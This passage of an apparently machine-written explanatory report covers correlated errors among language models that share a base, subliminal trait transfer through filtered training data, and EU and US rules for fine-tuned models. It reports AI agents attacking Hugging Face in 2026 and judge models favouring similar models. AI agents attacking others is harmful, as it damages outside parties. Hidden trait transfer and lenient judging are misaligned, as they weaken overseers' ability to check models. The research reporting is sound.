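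Yoon and colleagues checked their method on known cases. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same curves as its base. A model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own also matched its base, though less closely. These cases show that a derived model keeps its base's curves. The accusation also requires that independent models hardly ever have such similar curves, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Twelve models are too few for a reliable false alarm rate, and correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, even though most of the Qwen models in the comparison differ in size or design and can't be simple copies of one another. Each curve also reduces millions of parameters per layer to one number, so two developers who use similar layouts and training settings might get similar curves without sharing any parameters. Yoon and colleagues had no independently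 trained copy of Qwen's design to test this.

zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the accusation also cited a copyright notice in Huawei's released code that named the Qwen team. The notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, and Huawei said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. But a company can use another's code to train a model from scratch, so the notice doesn't show where the parameters came from. Pangu's tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model, is different from Qwen's. That counts slightly in Huawei's favour, although Yoon and colleagues suggest that Huawei could have replaced Qwen's tokenizer and retrained the affected parameters.

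The correlation of 0.927 was a good reason to investigate, but not enough to establish that Huawei had copied Qwen's parameters. Thakur and Khoury's later test provides much stronger evidence because it compares individual entries, but it can't compare an ordinary model with a mixture of experts. Saved checkpoints from the first days of Pangu's training would be more useful than any test on the finished model, because a model trained from scratch starts from random numbers and an upcycled one starts from its base model's parameters.

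## Do models fine-tuned from one base fail together?

A hospital might have two models check its radiology reports, hoping that the second will catch errors the first misses. Suppose each model misses 10% of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, about 10 will get past both models if their misses are independent, but 100 will if they miss the same ones.

Most real pairs are somewhere in between. If each checker misses a share *p* of the faults and both miss a share *b*, rearranging the earlier formula for shared misses gives their correlation:

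*ρ* = (*b* − *p*²) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

If 55 of the 1,000 faults get past both checkers, *ρ* is (0.055 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.5. Some researchers instead use "error consistency", which counts the cases where two models are both right or both wrong and corrects for chance. Here the checkers are both wrong in 5.5% of cases and both right in 85.5%, for a total of 91%. By chance, the total would be 82%, so error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), which is also 0.5. The two measures are always equal when the models are equally accurate.

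*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains mathematically why sharing a base can increase *b*. For a given fault, let *q* be the probability that a checker fine-tuned from a particular base misses it. Two checkers that a company fine-tunes separately from that base both miss it with probability *q*². Averaged over the bases the company might have used, this is E[*q*²]. Two checkers with independent bases both miss it with probability (E[*q*])², which is never larger. Suppose checkers fine-tuned from one base in ten always miss the fault, and checkers from the other bases never do. Two checkers with a shared base then both miss it 10% of the time, and two with independent bases 1% of the time. Repeating the fine-tuning from the shared base doesn't lower the 10%. But if *q* is the same for every base, sharing one doesn't make it more likely that both checkers miss the fault. Bases from different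 companies also may not be independent.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used data from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models' answers to 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice would give 13% and 33%. Unlike *ρ*, this rate leaves out how often the two models are wrong together. The rate matters most when models vote, since a shared wrong answer can win.

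Kim and colleagues then estimated what predicts this agreement. On the first leaderboard, it was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. (Two models can have the same architecture, or network design, without sharing any pretrained parameters.) On the second leaderboard, a shared company added only 2.2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models did.

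Some pairs were far more alike. A Llama model that handles images gave the same wrong answer as the text-only model it was based on for 97% of the questions both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.87%, although neither company had publicly described a relationship between them. An investigator with access to both models would have good reason to test whether they share ancestry.

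Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Their measure resembles error consistency, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that common ancestry wouldn't distort the result. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise in similarity.

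Goel and colleagues also showed that similarity can distort one model's judgement of another. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge without an answer key, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Even after adjusting for accuracy, the researchers found that all nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to the judge's own.

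### Does the model family matter?

Studies from 2026 disagree about how much a shared family adds to the correlation between models' errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The average error correlation was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, so even models from different families were far from independent. By one estimate, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

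In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where models chose the better of two answers, the average error correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question had correlations of about 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme values, and errors were not distinguishably more similar within a model family. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar fact-checking errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did.

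A family name is only a rough guide to ancestry, though. The two Qwen models have 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change a model's size, so neither is just a fine-tuned copy of the other. These studies show that buying from another company is a poor guarantee of independence, but they don't measure how much two models fine-tuned from the same base have in common.

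The average correlation between pairs can also make a large group look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gave 480 questions to 15 leading models. All 15 got the same 16 questions wrong, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model based on the average pairwise correlation, 0.46, predicted only 0.11%. The gap remained when the group had only one model from each provider. There seem to be some questions that nearly every model gets wrong, and adding more models doesn't help with those.

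Mistakes in the answer key could produce a similar pattern, because every model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. But such mistakes don't seem to explain most of the shared error in the numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the estimation questions, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A shared base can also help a trait spread from one model to another. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's trait by training on its output, even when that output is unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

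Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely following the original method. They gave a Qwen model, the "teacher", instructions saying that it loved cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They used software to remove any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, which left 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on those examples, without the instructions about cats. To test the student, they asked it 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

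The student named the teacher's animal more often than it had before training. When the animal was a wolf, the share of answers mentioning it rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with Qwen's usual instructions. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen. Their attempts with teachers and students that had started from different parameters mostly failed, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a study of how traits pass along a line of models.

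*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation for the failures. If teacher and student start from the same parameters, then under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher.

In a simplified version of the argument, both models start from *θ*₀ and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change *δ*. Let *J* be the matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on each output for the number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jδ*. A small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's parameters by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*, where *η* is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this goes the teacher's way, we multiply it by *δ*:

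*δ*ᵀ(*ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*) = *η*|*Jδ*|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change. If the trait affects the number outputs at all, the step moves the student towards that change.

A model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, illustrates this. Suppose its output for number prompts is *a* + 2*b*, while its tendency to name cats depends only on *a*. Giving the teacher its trait raises *a* by 0.1, so its number output rises by 0.1. Training the student to match that output raises *a* by 0.02 and *b* by 0.04, because both parameters affect it. The student has acquired a fifth of the teacher's added tendency to name cats from data that contained only numbers. In a model with a different base, the tendency might depend on other parameters, so matching the numbers could leave it unchanged or even reduce it.

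Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the same thing in the activations of real models. They found that the instructions about an animal mainly add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's activations. Fine-tuning on the numbers the teacher generates trains the student to add a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated those numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student. Models from different bases represent the same concept differently. Adding OLMo's own steering vectors to its activations made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

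### How much does subliminal learning depend on a shared base?

Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. It was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the student getting similar instructions in training and testing. When they tested the wolf student without Qwen's usual instructions, the share of its answers that mentioned wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1.

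Tang and colleagues also got the effect with full fine-tuning in a small model, Pythia-160M, so it isn't only a product of adapters. They also varied what the teacher and student shared. The table gives the share of students that were more likely to name the target animal than any control student was, and the median rise in that probability among those students, in percentage points. "Starting numbers" are the random parameters a model has before pretraining.

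| Teacher and student | Share of students | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting numbers, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting numbers, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting numbers and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can happen without a shared base, but a shared base makes it much stronger and more reliable. Among OLMo models, the effect appeared in 86% of students that came from the same pretrained model as their teacher, and in 37% to 48% of those that didn't. All of these models are very small by current standards, so the results are limited evidence about commercial ones.

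Preferences may pass between models with different bases more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between model families through such text, even though filters had removed references to them.

This matters for distillation, because developers such as DeepSeek train one model on the outputs of specialists that come from the same base. Tang and colleagues found that preferences also spread through on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities. They had screened out text that mentioned the target animal. If a hospital's supplier trained its second checker on the first one's outputs, the second checker could pick up hidden faults along with the skills, and reading the training data might not reveal them. But these experiments don't show that a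 tendency to overlook a certain kind of fracture would spread as easily as a preference for wolves, which is much simpler.

### How different can siblings be?

*EFSG* (2020) is an early, direct test of models with the same base. The researchers used software to generate sentences designed to fool a fine-tuned copy of BERT, an early language model from Google, then tried them on four copies that had gone through the same fine-tuning and differed only by chance. On a grammar task, the copies misclassified about 99% of the sentences, but by the paper's stricter measure, only about 40% of those that fooled the first copy also fooled others. On a paraphrasing task, the figures were 97% and 60%. So even models with the same base and fine-tuning data shared many weaknesses, but not all.

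Different fine-tuning can make models from one base behave much more differently. In the experiment by Betley, Tan and colleagues, the GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code often gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and the one fine-tuned on secure code did not. The fault came from the fine-tuning, so the two models did not share it. Fine-tuning for different jobs may therefore reduce some shared failures but leave those that come from the base.

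AI agents from the same company can also behave differently during one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved in the wider incident, and *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* (noze) reports that 700 of them took part in the attack. If all 1,200 had the same parameters, the difference in behavior must have come from their contexts or from chance. If they ran on several models, differences in parameters may also have contributed. The agents were exchanging messages, so we can't treat the 700 as independent failures.

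### "Many, not one"

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that AI developers should build teams of different models instead of trying to make one model that is best at everything. They rely on research about human groups, including a mathematical result by Hong and Page that a diverse group can outperform a group of experts on a sufficiently hard problem. When one person's method gets stuck, someone with another method may be able to continue from there. Diverse groups also keep unpopular ideas alive. For decades most researchers thought stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, and the correct theory, that a bacterial infection causes them, survived because a few people kept working on it.

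Singer and Garzino Demo think these benefits don't depend on anything specifically human. AI teams might even get them more easily, since models don't have personal conflicts. But the argument requires members that get stuck in different places. They don't count a mixture of experts as a team, because its "experts" train together and share blind spots. They also don't think it is enough to ask one model to criticise its own work.

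Of three suggested ways to make AI agents differ, the cheapest is to run the same model several times with more randomness. In one set of estimates from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model, compared with 0.59 between answers from different models. Repeated runs can average out random variation, but not the model's consistent errors.

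A developer can also give copies of a model different roles, such as economist and political theorist. This might help with problems that need a wide range of ideas, but it can't add knowledge that the base model lacks.

The most thorough method is to use models with different training data or architectures. Singer and Garzino Demo expect this to make errors "far less likely to be correlated", but the evidence is mixed. One of their examples is Mamba, an alternative to the usual language-model architecture. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggested that switching to Mamba may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse. Using different models didn't help much with the numerical estimates either. If the 15 models had independent biases, averaging their answers should have reduced the bias by a factor of √15, or about 3.9, but on three of the four data sets it hardly shrank.

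Forecasting seems to have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. A team of these three assistants would be much less diverse than the human groups Singer and Garzino Demo have in mind.

Other results support these findings. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how different 38 models were by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. Two answers have many patterns in common if a compression program can store them together in little more space than one. On ten separate tests, chance-corrected agreement in errors averaged 0.167 for the pairs of models with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar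 pairs. The relationship held after adjustment for ability and similarity of meaning, but it was modest. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

Most of these tests have a single correct answer, so they provide little evidence about scientific discovery, Singer and Garzino Demo's main concern. Two models might make the same mistakes on an exam and still propose different experiments. But the tests are relevant to using one model to check another's work, because a checker that makes the same mistakes is likely to miss them.

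Choosing models for diversity can also mean using less accurate ones. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank applicants. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models from different companies. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

The balance can be different when a second model only has to catch what the first one misses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average error correlation of 0.07 between leading models and open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies. If the same correlations applied to our hospital, two leading models that each missed 10% of faults would together miss about 4.8%. If the hospital replaced one of them with an open-weight model that missed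 20%, the pair would miss only about 2.8%:

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.07 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.028

The checker that does worse on its own would be the better choice, provided it didn't raise too many false alarms. To test whether this holds for two particular models, the hospital would need to run both on the same set of known faults and count how many both models missed.

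## How does the law decide whether a fine-tuned model is a new model?

A regulator often has to decide whether a fine-tuned model is a new model, because someone must document it and answer for its risks. A hospital can count the faults that two models both miss without settling that question.

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a "general-purpose AI model", roughly a model that can do a wide range of tasks. According to the Act's preamble, such models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when this happens. The European Commission explains when in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August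 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### One provider and one pretraining run

The European Commission acknowledges that it is hard to say where one model stops and another starts, because developers distil, compress and merge models as they work. It therefore uses the word "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pretraining run, and any later work on it by the provider, or by a contractor on the provider's behalf, counts as part of the same model, before or after release. Fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model are therefore the same model if the original provider makes them, but this rule does not cover versions that another company makes for itself.

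A provider therefore keeps one set of documents for the model and updates it as the model changes. For the most advanced models, the provider must also assess and reduce serious risks throughout the model's lifecycle.

The broad definition also affects deadlines. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, and this deadline applies throughout a model's lifecycle. On a literal reading, a company that fine-tuned a 2024 base model in 2026 would still have until August 2027, but a company that pretrained a new model in 2026 would not.

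### When another firm becomes a provider

The Commission treats a firm that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the firm significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). It cites the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type.

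As an indicative test, the European Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. If the original training took *C*₀ operations and the modification took *C*ₘ, the firm becomes a provider when

*C*ₘ > *C*₀/3

A firm that doesn't know *C*₀ and can't estimate it uses a fixed figure instead of *C*₀/3. If the original model has systemic risk, the figure is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, because the Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are among the most advanced. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², because the Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose once its training compute exceeds 10²³.

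A firm that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document its own modification and the data it used. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The firm must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

Sometimes it isn't obvious who modified the model. A firm can send its training examples to the original provider's online fine-tuning service and never hold the weights. The Commission would judge such cases individually, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

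### The same training by two companies

Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the threshold is 10²⁵. A hospital software firm that fine-tunes it with 10²³ operations, about 0.3% of the original compute, does not become a provider. A second firm uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 40% of the original compute, and becomes the provider of a modified model with systemic risk.

Now suppose the original provider does the second firm's training itself, with the same data and settings. It might end up with exactly the same parameters, but under the guidelines the result still counts as the original model, which has now had 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations of training.

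This way of counting models makes more sense for assigning responsibility than for describing the models. The original provider is already responsible for everything from pretraining onwards, so calling its own fine-tune a new model would not make anyone else responsible. The second firm, however, has no duties as a model provider until it crosses the threshold. The European Commission also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification by another firm will change the risks.

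The outcome can also depend on what a firm knows. A third firm that uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations has used about 17% of the original figure. If it knows that figure, it is not a provider. If it can't find out or estimate the figure, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ applies and the firm is a provider.

The company with separate radiology, tax and code models would therefore be the provider of one general-purpose model if it had pretrained the base itself, but would not be the provider of any general-purpose model if it had licensed the base and fine-tuned it lightly.

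### How the April 2025 draft differed

The EU AI Office's earlier *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, from April 2025, proposed a rule that treated the two companies more alike. It separated "distinct models" from "model versions". A new pretraining run would always produce a distinct model, and so would a large enough modification, even by the original provider.

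The draft thresholds were fixed numbers. For the duties of all general-purpose providers, the threshold was a third of the compute that made a model general-purpose, which the draft put at 10²², so about 3 × 10²¹. For the systemic-risk duties it was about 3 × 10²⁴. Applied to the model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the two versions give these results:

| Training | Done by | April draft | July guidelines |
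|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | another firm | new provider, ordinary duties | no new provider |
| 10²³ | original provider | distinct model for ordinary duties only | same model |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | another firm | new provider, systemic-risk duties | new provider, systemic-risk duties |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | original provider | distinct model | same model |

The final guidelines raised the general-purpose threshold to 10²³. The European Commission had based the lower figure partly on models that universities and non-profit groups trained purely for research, but later decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover.

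Its reason for replacing fixed thresholds with a ratio comes from a standard estimate of training compute:

*C* ≈ 6*PD*

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in training. A modification with *D*ₘ tokens takes about 6*PD*ₘ operations, so

*C*ₘ/*C*₀ ≈ *D*ₘ/*D*₀

The size of the model cancels out. A firm fine-tuning a large model would cross a fixed threshold after much less data than a firm fine-tuning a small one, and the Commission wanted to treat them equally.

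But the ratio makes the result depend on how much data the original developer used. Suppose two models have 8 billion parameters each, and one was pretrained on 3 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion. Training either on a further 1.2 trillion tokens takes the same amount of compute, but this is 40% of the first model's original compute and 8% of the second's, so a firm becomes a provider only if it trains the first.

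The draft also had a safeguard for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. If a firm's extra training took the total past 10²⁵ operations, the firm became a provider with systemic-risk duties, because the original provider would not have had to assess those risks. The final rules for modifiers omit this safeguard. If a firm adds 2 × 10²⁴ operations to a model that took 9 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the added compute is only 22% of the original. The one-third test doesn't make the firm a provider, though the Commission could still argue that the firm had significantly changed the systemic risk.

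### Is compute the right measure?

The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but prefers it because companies can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. It expects few modifications by outside developers to cross the threshold for now, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, object that the compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. A little fine-tuning can remove a model's safety guardrails, while a great deal of training may make less practical difference. In the insecure-code experiment, for example, fine-tuning on 6,000 examples changed the model's behaviour well beyond code. If each example had 500 tokens, one pass through them would be 3 million tokens. That is 0.00003%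 of a pretraining run on 10 trillion tokens, or about a millionth of the threshold.

The one-third test can also miss gradual change. If one firm adds 25% to the original compute, and another takes the result and adds the same amount, neither crosses the threshold. The final model has had 50% more training compute than the original, but neither firm has to document it as a model provider.

In principle, the European Commission has some room to deal with small but harmful fine-tunes, since the main criterion is a significant change and the compute test is only indicative. But its *General FAQ* describes the test more strictly, stating that firms that modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it defines as modifications that use more than a third of the original compute. The FAQ still gave this rule in April 2026. A firm with a small but harmful fine-tune would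 therefore have a good argument that it had relied on the Commission's advice.

Sun and colleagues discuss two alternatives. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how much the modified model's behaviour differs from the original's, either directly or through proxies. Hacker and Holweg propose sorting modifications by type, so that minor fine-tuning would be insubstantial, while major fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and jailbreaking would be substantial. Sun and colleagues object that the second proposal only shifts the dispute to what "substantial" means, and that neither proposal first defines the model being modified.

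Testing behaviour comes closest to what a regulator wants to know, but the result depends on which questions are asked and how much difference is allowed, and a small firm may not be able to afford the tests. Regulators could still use compute as a cheap first check, and use behavioural tests for modifications that remove safeguards or add dangerous abilities.

To estimate whether a merged model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, a provider includes the compute used to train the models it combined. For a distilled model, the provider can leave out the compute used to train the teacher, but must include the compute the teacher used to generate any training data that isn't public. Two models with similar skills can therefore have very different official compute totals.

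### Later training in US statutes

California and New York add the computing operations used in later training to the original total. California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), applies to "frontier" models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says this total includes the initial training and subsequent fine-tuning or modifications.

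New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version, which closely follows California's law, on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered a model only if the compute had also cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version uses California's definition of the models it covers.

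The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier model as "a foundation model that was trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10²⁶ operations. The total includes "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. A company that pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model. The European example, with 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations in all, would fall well below the threshold.

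The position of an outside firm that fine-tunes another company's model is less clear. New York defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use enough compute to meet the definition. A software firm that adds 10²³ operations to another company's frontier model has not used the required 10²⁶ itself, so on the most natural reading it isn't a frontier developer. But the total also includes the original training run, and the text doesn't specify that the same company must have done both.

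New York also has a rule for new versions, which applies to the original developer. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The New York State Assembly text sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they decide when a modification is large enough to count, so they mostly set the standard themselves. A fine-tune that counts as part of the same model's lifecycle in Europe may therefore require a new public report in New York.

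An older California law uses similar language. It requires developers to post documentation about their training data each time they release a generative AI system or "a substantial modification" to one, according to the legislative digest that CalMatters reproduces.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have treated a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a "covered model derivative" and left the original developer with some responsibility for it. If the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, the result would have been a covered model in its own right. That compute threshold was 30% of the bill's main threshold of 10²⁶ operations, an approach close to the AI Office's draft of the following year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, he considered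 it overreach because it applied stringent standards to basic AI functions.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

All these rules apply to modified models, so applying them requires distinguishing the model from the rest of the product. Under the EU's AI Act, a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act has separate duties for providers of high-risk systems, so a firm that licenses a model for its radiology product may have duties for the system even if it has none for the model.

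Sun and colleagues looked for a clear boundary between AI models and AI systems in 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", including some duplicates. Most of the official definitions go back to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the system's environment, like a map the system consults. By 2024 it was also using the word for a core component of a system and for any function that turns inputs into outputs. The OECD deliberately left legal responsibility out of its definition of an AI system, but the EU based its own definition on the OECD's and uses it to determine responsibility.

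From the OECD's 2024 text, Sun and colleagues derived three criteria for what belongs to a model. It must be a core component that the system uses to produce outputs from inputs, its parameters must change during training, and they must usually stay fixed after release. They applied these criteria to the parts of a typical language-model product:

| Part | In the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes | they meet all three criteria |
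| Adapter | yes | its parameters are trained and adjust the base |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | no | it is text |
| Database that the model searches | no | it holds data, and may belong to the system |
| Safety filter | sometimes | some filters have trained parameters |

Sun and colleagues then simplified the definition to "trained parameters and their architecture". The architecture is the exact pattern of calculation that uses the parameters. If several trained parts produce one output together and can't do so separately, they form one model. So a base and its adapter are one model. But Sun and colleagues don't claim to settle when a modification creates a new model, so their definition doesn't show how to count a base with many interchangeable adapters.

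The scheme is weakest in how it treats safety filters. Its criteria would put some trained filters inside the model, but elsewhere Sun and colleagues treat output filters as parts of the system. It seems more sensible to count a filter that can run separately, such as the classifier that screens Fable 5.1's traffic, as another model in the same system. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would then be the same model used in two different systems.

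The titles developers give their documents don't closely match the distinction between a model and a system. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but switched to "System Card" with GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google still used "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document also covers safety filters in the product.

In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the model could already write such material, but the court focused on what they had added, including changes to the system prompt and the safety settings. In the United States, a settlement with the facial recognition company Clearview AI restricted access to its database of faces but did not restrict its recognition algorithm. European regulators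 objected to Clearview's whole process, from collecting the photographs to converting them into biometric data.

### Fine-tuned models as derivative works

Under the US Copyright Act, a work "based upon one or more preexisting works," such as a translation of a novel, is a derivative work. The translator needs the novelist's permission and owns only what the translator added. By analogy, a fine-tuned model is a derivative of its base, a new work that still contains much of the old one.

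The European Commission uses this language when it discusses open-source licences, which it expects to let people modify a model and redistribute "the resulting derivative work under different licence terms". So the hospital software firm's fine-tune with 10²³ operations can be a derivative work for licensing, even though it doesn't make the firm a provider.

Copyright has no equivalent of the one-third test. The novelist keeps the rights to whatever remains of the novel, however much a translator adds. The closest parallel in the EU rules is that a new provider only has to document the modification, just as the translator owns only the additions.

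The analogy may fail in court, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all. US copyright law requires a human author, and training software sets the weights. Developers therefore also rely on contracts, which can cover more than copyright does. Under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, anyone who uses the model or its outputs to train another AI model and then distributes that model must start its name with "Llama". This applies even to a distilled model that contains none of Llama's parameters.

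## Under what conditions could one general model and a learning algorithm do the work of many professions?

The company with the radiology, tax and code models covers three professions. As long as it keeps the base model and its training software, it can make more models, such as one for surveyors or translators, whenever a customer asks. Whether this amounts to one AI that can do every job depends on what "can" means. It could mean being able to do a job now, as a qualified doctor can treat patients, or being able to learn it, as a bright school-leaver can become a doctor, an accountant or a surveyor.

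### Able to do every job, or able to learn every job

Definitions of advanced AI have often required the ability to do work well, as a doctor can. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that would far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects that such definitions confuse learning with competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for doing the work well. The two abilities usually go together in people, so the confusion rarely matters. But an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a model and then releasing a fixed version that works without learning.

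Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he doesn't think a single system needs to contain them all. A group of AI development services could build a system for each new task without changing themselves. He expects translation, theorem proving and aircraft design to come from largely separate systems that call on one another. To improve a system, developers would pool data from its many running copies, train an upgrade centrally and send it out. The company in the example works much like this. Its training software is the development service and its three models are the products, although Drexler's argument doesn't require the products to share a pretrained model.

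The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo accepted part of this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought specialised services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built one system that could do nearly everything. For example, a model might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do.

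But he doubted that specialised services could compete with a unified system in the long run. Many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service for understanding ideas and another for writing essays would share that work. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so it would be more efficient to build those faculties once. And a system that picked up new tasks as quickly as people do wouldn't need constant retraining.

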